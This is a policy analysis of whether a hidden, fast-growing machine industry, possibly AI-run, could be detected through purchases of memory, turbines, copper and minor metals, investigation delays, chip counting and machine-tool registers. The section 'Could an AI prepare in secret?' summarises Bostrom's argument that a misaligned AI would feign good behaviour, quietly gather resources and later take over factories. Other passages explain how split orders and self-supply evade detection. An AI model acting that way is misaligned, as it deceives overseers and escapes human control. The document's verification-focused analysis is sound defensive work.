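AI had much larger effects on some narrower markets. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside an AI processor. As they moved production to these stacks, ordinary memory became scarce too. The spot price of a common computer memory chip more than tripled between September and December 2025.

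Another example is PJM, an electricity market covering all or part of 13 American states, where the owners of power stations sell promises to be available in a future year. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day in one auction to $269.92 in the next, held in July 2024. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost to data centres, including some that were only planned. The price reached a cap in both 2025 auctions.

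Buyers of heavy power equipment mostly faced longer waits. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most large gas turbines, and by 2025 a new customer could wait five years or more for one. S&P Global puts the industry's order book that year at well over $100 billion. Large transformers commonly took more than two years to arrive.

AI is a much bigger customer in these markets than in copper. Producers also need years to build a memory plant or expand a turbine factory, whereas scrap and warehouse stocks reach the market within weeks of a copper shortage. Nobody can store unused power-station capacity for later, and a server can't run without memory. In an invented example, a new customer takes 15% of a market whose supply and demand elasticities add up to 0.15. By the rule in the previous section, the price would double. A new customer taking 2% of the copper market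 would raise the copper price by about 3%.

Such a market would also react strongly to a hidden machine industry, but if memory became 20% more expensive next year, most observers would blame AI companies, and they would probably be right. The manufacturer's waiting list is better evidence than the price because the manufacturer has a name and delivery address for every order.

### From chipmaking machines to sand

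A revealing input has few makers, few innocent users and no good substitute, and is hard to make at home. On those criteria, a reasonable ranking is:

| Rank | Input | What makes it revealing | What could hide a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines that print the finest circuits on chips | One maker, ASML, which also services them | An industry that buys finished chips doesn't need them |
| 2 | Advanced AI chips and their memory | A few makers, export licences, high prices | Smuggling, rented computing and the AI boom |
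| 3 | Large turbines and transformers | Long waiting lists and very heavy deliveries | Orders for ordinary data centres, or a switch to solar power |
| 4 | Precision machine tools | Licences and promises about their use | Thousands of honest factories, and tools that can make parts for more tools |
| 5 | Dysprosium, gallium and other minor metals | A small purchase can move the price | Private contracts, export bans and finished parts that already contain the metal |
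| 6 | Copper and nickel | Exchange prices and detailed statistics | Very large markets and, for copper, a good substitute |
| 7 | Iron, cement and sand | Hardly anything, except the volume at the site | Local suppliers in almost every country |

Machine tools rank lower than their share of the industry would suggest because so many firms buy them. The ranking also assumes that manufacturers cooperate. When someone inside a company helps the buyer, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro, even AI chips can go missing for years.

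Copper demand is a less revealing sign of hidden industry because aluminium can often replace copper in electrical equipment. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times larger and heavier. A hidden industry could accept the extra size and weight in most places, though S&P Global notes that a rack of AI servers has little room for thicker cables.

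Making aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, so an industry that smelted its own instead of buying it would need more power. Ore would be easy to find, because miners already extract about 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year and clay also contains aluminium.

Iron is harder still to track. The world mines about 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore a year, so a buyer of 25 million tonnes would take only 1%. For the platinum-group metals, 1% is about 5 tonnes. Builders usually get sand and cement from nearby, so construction, the largest item in Binder's mix, might leave almost nothing in customs records.

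### Energy

A factory on the public grid pays for electricity for as long as it runs. A factory with its own solar panels and batteries buys them once and then needs only replacements. Gas turbines are in between, because the owner still has to buy fuel or control a gas field.

An industry's electricity use indicates how large it is, while its equipment orders indicate how fast it is growing. A hidden industry that uses 100 megawatts from its own generators would need another 100 megawatts of generating capacity to double in size, and 200 more to double again. If it stops growing, its orders nearly stop, even though it may be using more power than a city.

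Solar panels would be the easiest equipment to buy without being noticed. Running a 100-megawatt load day and night might take 500 megawatts of panels, which is less than 0.1% of what the world installs in a year. But the panels would cover roughly 10 square kilometres, so they would be easier to find in satellite images than in customs records.

Avoiding fuel purchases would slow the industry's growth. With factories running day and night and no construction delays, Binder's model gives a doubling time of 0.9 years with today's energy mix, 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 years with solar panels and batteries. Ten doublings would take about 9 years with today's mix and 15 with solar. Much higher oil and gas costs would narrow the difference.

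Private power stations are also becoming more common for ordinary reasons. S&P Global reports that data-centre companies are considering sites with their own gas or renewable power, some with no grid connection, because utilities cannot supply them quickly enough. An order for generators at a remote site would therefore be weak evidence of hidden industry unless the customer had no known reason to need them.

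A hidden plant that does use the grid is easiest to notice where the grid is small. S&P Global expects data centres to use as much as 14% of American electricity by 2030 and 23% of Ireland's. A plant that would barely show in American electricity statistics could be a noticeable part of Ireland's total.

### One path, starting with 100 tonnes of copper

Suppose a machine industry starts by using 100 tonnes of copper a year, and its copper use grows in proportion to its size. At the price in early December 2026, 100 tonnes would cost about $1.2 million. That is enough copper for 12,500 humanoid robots containing 8 kilograms each, or for about 4 megawatts of data centre capacity. The world market is 28 million tonnes a year.

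The machine industry's demand has to grow 2,800-fold, or double about 11.5 times, to reach 1% of the market (280,000 tonnes). Reaching 12% takes about 15 doublings. In the previous section's main estimate, demand equal to 1% of the market raised the price by 1.7%, and 12% raised it by 20%.

An industry that makes 90% of its own copper has to grow tenfold, or about 3.3 doublings, before it buys as much copper as one that makes none.

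| Doublings | Copper used, tonnes a year | Purchases with no closure, share of world market | Purchases with 90% closure, share of world market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0004% | 0.00004% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 102,000 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 11.5 | 280,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 14.8 | 2.8 million | 10% | 1% |
| 15.0 | 3.4 million | 12% | 1.2% |
| 18.4 | 34 million | More than the whole market | 12% |

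An industry that doubled every year and bought all its copper would reach 1% of the copper market after eleven and a half years and 12% after fifteen. If the market grew at an ordinary 2.5% a year, it would be about a third larger by the time the industry reached 1%, which would delay that point by about five months.

The demand would still be new to producers, because when an industry doubles every year, half of its demand at any time was added in the past year. Mines would have had little time to respond, so the first-year elasticities are the right ones to use.

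A minor metal could reveal the industry much sooner. If each robot contained 3 kilograms of strong magnets that were 3% dysprosium, it would need 90 grams of the metal. If all the copper went into robots, the industry would start by using just over a tonne of dysprosium a year. Its use would reach 100 tonnes a year, enough to raise the price by about 20%, after about 6.5 doublings. If only a tenth of the copper went into robots, this would take almost 10 doublings, still about five fewer than copper needs for the same price rise. The industry could avoid buying dysprosium by using magnets without rare earths, but those are far weaker, so its motors would be bulkier.

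High closure for copper would also require mines or a very large supply of scrap. When purchases reached 1% of the market, an industry with 90% closure would be producing about 2.5 million tonnes of copper a year itself, as much as three to four mines the size of Grasberg in Indonesia, the world's second-largest. Producing that much from ore, which now contains about 0.5% copper on average, would mean digging up and crushing some 500 million tonnes of rock a year. By the time purchases reached 12% of the market, the industry would be producing more copper than all of today's mines together, and outsiders would have noticed its mines long before they noticed its purchases.

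Davidson and Hadshar's acceleration would change the timing. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the doubling time keeps halving after every three doublings. An industry that bought all its copper would then reach 1% of the copper market after about five and a half years and 12% only three months later. A monthly price series would record only a few data points in that time.

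## Would the signs be read in time?

Investigators can stop a hidden industry only if they notice its purchases, work out what they are for and persuade a government to act while the industry is still small. Past cases show roughly how long each step takes. Dividing the total time by the industry's doubling time gives the number of times it would double before a government acted.

### From a purchase to a decision

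Trade data take about two months to reach an outside analyst. When Godsey and Lincy tested one large commercial service, most of its foreign records were about two months old. Goldman's gold nowcast comes out seven or eight weeks after the month it covers.

Analysing the data takes longer than waiting for it to appear. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It published this on 9 September 2026, more than eight months after the last shipment. If the data took two months to appear, that leaves at least six months for the analysis and writing.

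Investigations can take years. American prosecutors filed the first charges in the Ghasempour case 22 months after Dutch officers intercepted the first measuring system. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024 and was still open in November 2026.

Governments then have to decide what to do. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, American plans to control exports of high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the rule arrived in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a harder line on China, describes a slower response. Chip orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, surged for a year before the Commerce Department issued guidance on a gap in its rules. Even then, companies that had bought chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice.

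With six months for the decision, the four steps add up to three years.

| Step | Delay | Doublings, if the industry doubles every year | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade data reach an analyst | 2 months | 0.2 | 2 | 9 |
| Analysis | 6 months | 0.5 | 6 | 26 |
| Investigation | 22 months | 1.8 | 22 | 96 |
| Political decision | 6 months | 0.5 | 6 | 26 |
| Total | 36 months | 3 | 36 | 157 |

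Three doublings make an industry eight times larger. Thirty-six would make it 69 billion times larger, which is physically impossible, so an industry growing that fast would hit some other limit long before the investigators finished.

An industry needs 6.6 doublings to grow from 1% of a market to 100%. If it doubled every year, this would take more than six and a half years, and a three-year delay would let it grow from 1% to 8%. If it doubled every month, it would reach 100% in less than seven months, before an analysis like the one by C4ADS was ready. If it doubled every week, it would reach 100% in 46 days, when the trade data for the first day's purchases would not yet be available.

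The same arithmetic gives the size at which investigators have to notice the industry. Suppose a government wants to act before a machine industry uses 10% of the world's copper, or 2.8 million tonnes a year. With a three-year delay, investigators have to notice the industry when it uses 350,000 tonnes a year if it doubles every year, or 40 grams a year if it doubles every month. Cutting the delay to three months raises the threshold for monthly doubling to 350,000 tonnes a year, but for weekly doubling the threshold is only about 340 tonnes, not much more than the aluminium that Khan's Malaysian workshop bought.

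Market prices appear every day, so they avoid the first delay. But by the main estimate for copper, hidden demand would have to reach 12% of the market to raise the price by 20%, and an industry of that size would need only three more doublings to reach about 100% of the market.

The three-year total probably overstates how long the process would take in an emergency. The steps can overlap, and a frightened government can act on less evidence than a trial requires. Several of the delays in earlier cases were also deliberate, as when British and American agencies watched Khan's Libyan deal for more than three years. But all these cases ended in discovery, and the average hidden purchase may take longer to find or never be found.

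### Very fast growth would need few suppliers

An industry could hardly keep doubling every week if it bought any of its inputs. New customers for large gas turbines already wait five years or more, and no manufacturer could double its deliveries to one customer every week. Even an industry that bought only 1% of its inputs would soon have to slow to its suppliers' pace.

Stockpiles would not help for long. Suppose the industry starts with a year's supply of some part at its present rate of use, like Huawei's stock of memory. The stock would last about nine months if use doubled every year, a little over three months if it doubled every month, and about five weeks if it doubled every week.

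An industry could therefore grow this quickly only if it made almost all of its own inputs, so customs officers and banks would see little of it however quickly they worked. Procurement records are useful mainly in the earlier, slower period, when the industry would double about once a year according to Binder's growth model.

### Could an AI prepare in secret?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that an AI with goals its makers would oppose has a good reason to hide them while people can still switch it off. It would behave well, gather resources quietly, and act openly only when it was strong enough not to need secrecy.

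Past procurement cases give this argument some support. Khan's network and Ardakani both split their purchases into orders that revealed little on their own. Coordinating many small orders takes patience and careful bookkeeping, and a capable AI would have plenty of both. It could also do much of its preparation, such as designing machines and planning factories, on computers it already had access to, while buying almost nothing.

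Turning designs into factories takes metal, land and electricity. Front companies can hide who is buying a large transformer, but someone still has to deliver a machine that weighs hundreds of tonnes. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. In an online discussion of it, one commenter argues that if a secret project's AI had to build robots, use them to build better robots, and then build computers and armies of drones, other countries would very likely notice and bomb it.

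But the commenter is describing a world that has given up advanced computing and robotics, where any robot factory would look strange. The commenter adds that a world full of robots would be more dangerous, because a secretly built AI could plan to take over existing factories and data centres. An AI that did this would buy hardly anything itself, so procurement records would give little warning of it.

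Rapid growth in the open economy would also make a hidden industry harder to detect. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the scenario, in which the American economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33 and countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. An economy that doubles every year grows by 1% in about five days, while one growing at an ordinary 2.5% a year takes nearly five months. A statistical office that misdated factory openings by a week could therefore miss a hidden industry equal to 1% of the fast-growing economy.

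The same figures are also somewhat reassuring, because the hidden industry has to grow faster than the open economy to catch up. If both double every year, the hidden industry stays at 1%. If it doubled every six months instead, it would gain one doubling a year on the open economy and would still need more than six and a half years to match it.

### AI would help both sides

Investigators would have AI too. Arterburn and colleagues found the leads in their pilot with fairly simple software, and current AI systems could also read the invoices, company registers and planning applications behind each lead. They would be particularly useful for adding up orders placed with many suppliers, which nobody did for Iraq's separators.

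*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available but will also flood analysts with disinformation and noise, and concludes that human sources will matter more. That fits the Khan case, in which informants revealed what the paperwork did not. But a machine industry would employ few people or none, so there would be fewer insiders to recruit. Its suppliers, lorry drivers and neighbours could describe what went in and out without knowing what the site was for, as the Yugoslav builders at Tarmiya could have done.

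*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a model in which secret nuclear programmes gain more than the outsiders trying to detect them. The model assumes that AI improves the technology useful to a secret programme along an S-shaped curve, while detection improves in steps. During the steep part of the curve, detection falls behind between steps, and outsiders become less certain that they would notice a programme. The simulations only show what would happen if hiding improved faster than detection, and we cannot tell from the historical cases whether it will.

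AI would also speed up some steps much more than others. Suppose it cut the analysis from six months to one week and the investigation from 22 months to one. The total would fall from three years to a little over nine months, nearly all of it spent waiting for data and politicians. In that time, the industry would not quite double if it were doubling every year, but would double nine times if it were doubling every month.

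If investigators could read customs declarations directly as traders file them, they would avoid most of the wait for data. The political step is harder to shorten, though governments could agree beforehand on what evidence would trigger an inspection.

### How many chips could a state hide?

The AI 2040 scenario, published in July 2026, has a supplement that estimates how much a government could hide, though it covers chips and not factories. It assumes that China begins diverting AI chips a year before the agreement with the United States and does so competently, and that the American government competently carries out the scenario's policies. The supplement gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing capacity that China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

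The estimate subtracts the chips that inspectors could find from the total. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that most AI chips are in enormous data centres, which inspectors can find directly because each uses as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors can trace most of the other chips through the customer records of the companies that design and make them. Together these methods should find about 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it looks like a cautious estimate rather than a central one.

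A second model estimates what a hidden project could do with its chips, based on the idea that AI progress depends heavily on computing capacity. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million at that time and uses about half of those for AI research, so the hidden project has about one two-hundredth of the open projects' research capacity. Astral Codex Ten reports that even with 1.5% of the world's chips, a hidden project would take more than a decade to reach the point where AI improves itself rapidly.

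Better algorithms could undermine this calculation, because a hidden project can make each chip more useful by copying a published method or discovering a new one, without obtaining more chips. The plan tries to limit this by slowing research on algorithms while letting the number of chips grow. Several commenters doubt that regulators could do so.

Recent smuggling offers a rough check on the supplement's range. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, about 3% of world capacity and more than twice the top of the range. But this took place over more than two years of weak enforcement, and many of the buyers were ordinary companies that would have had no reason to hide their chips from a Chinese inspector. By the start of 2029, the same chips would be only 0.3% of the scenario's 200 million, and the oldest would be near the end of their working lives. The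 range is therefore plausible for an agreement in 2029 with strict enforcement, but too low for one made now.

American officials would also start with a poor idea of how many chips they were looking for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates of China's total, which both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It treats that number as reliable only to within a factor of ten, so a hidden stock of 500,000 would fall well within the margin of error.

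In a follow-up post, *Plan A*, the forecasters say that they remain very uncertain and that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects. The commenter who expected robot factories to attract bombs put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70%, but gave no calculation.

The estimate uses a high standard, "unambiguous evidence." American suspicions in the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran would not have met it. If ambiguous evidence were enough to trigger an inspection, a state could safely hide less, but inspectors would also investigate more innocent parties.

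An article in War on the Rocks compares this choice with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. Both numbers were political rather than seismological judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also treats the certainty a verifier needs as a political choice.

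### Why proposals count chips instead of searching for sites

Most plans for verifying an AI agreement start at the chip factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of calculations used to train an AI system. The coalition would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners use them for.

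Hidden data centres are hard to find. A government could put one inside a steelworks that already has a large power connection. It could also divide the chips among many small sites, since improvements in distributed training increasingly let separate data centres work as one. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there are no hidden data centres, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong places.

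Counting chips avoids this problem. If factories have made 10 million chips, and inspectors can find 9.7 million in registered data centres and proof that 200,000 have been scrapped, then the inspectors know that 100,000 are missing, even if they don't know where those chips are. The count is possible because so few companies are involved. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

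Chips could also help report their own location. A chip with a built-in secret key can sign a reply to a distant server, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. An owner who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, so designers would have to protect the key well. Astral Codex Ten says the equipment for monitoring registered data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo's team puts the initial cost at several billion dollars, according to 80,000 Hours.

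An accurate count of chips depends on an accurate starting figure, and Nvidia's incomplete count of Megaspeed's chips suggests that this figure could be hard to get. Chips sold before the register began are the hardest to trace, and a state that expected an agreement would have a strong reason to buy early.

### What a register of machine tools or robots would need

A register could extend Japan's rules for exported machine tools, including the limits on moving them, to every precise machine tool and every capable robot. It would need a serial number for each machine, a report whenever one is sold, moved or scrapped, and inspectors who could visit the owner.

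Counting the existing machine tools would be much harder than counting chips. Machine tools last for decades, come from many manufacturers across many countries, and are often resold, and nobody has a list of all those now in use. The register would also need a threshold. Including every workshop lathe would give inspectors too much to check, while a high threshold would let a hidden industry grow using slightly worse machines, much as Iraq bought graphite just below nuclear grade.

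The deeper difficulty is that machine tools can make more machine tools, so a gap that would be tolerable in a register of chips could make a register of machines useless. Suppose a register covers 99% of a million chips. The 10,000 missing chips can't multiply, and most of them will have failed after some years. But if the register missed 10,000 machines that each built one copy of itself a year, and the copies did the same, there would be 1.28 million unregistered machines after seven years, more than the register originally covered.

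It would therefore make more sense to register the parts that a machine industry could not make itself. Every robot and computer-controlled machine tool needs chips, and most need precision bearings and position sensors. As long as the industry had to buy these parts, the number sold would limit how many machines anyone could build, including unregistered copies. The register would lose its value once the industry could make the parts too, so inspectors would need to watch especially for purchases of chipmaking equipment.

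Robots, however, may run on fairly ordinary chips, which are harder to control than the ones in AI data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses a similar problem with consumer electronics. At present nobody could collect 5–10% of a year's consumer hardware without attracting attention, but somebody might if production grew enough. The AI Futures Project suggests acting if output looks likely to reach about twice today's level, by putting a tradable limit on sales, redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI, or both. An industry that built robots by the hundred million would pass that level quickly, and a chip that was useless for training AI might still run a robot.

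In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, countries agree to keep AI-driven industrial growth inside special economic zones that all of them can monitor. A large automated factory outside a zone would already be a violation, so inspectors would not need to work out what it was making. The Iranian procurement channel similarly made it a violation to buy listed goods outside the channel, but somebody still had to find those purchases.
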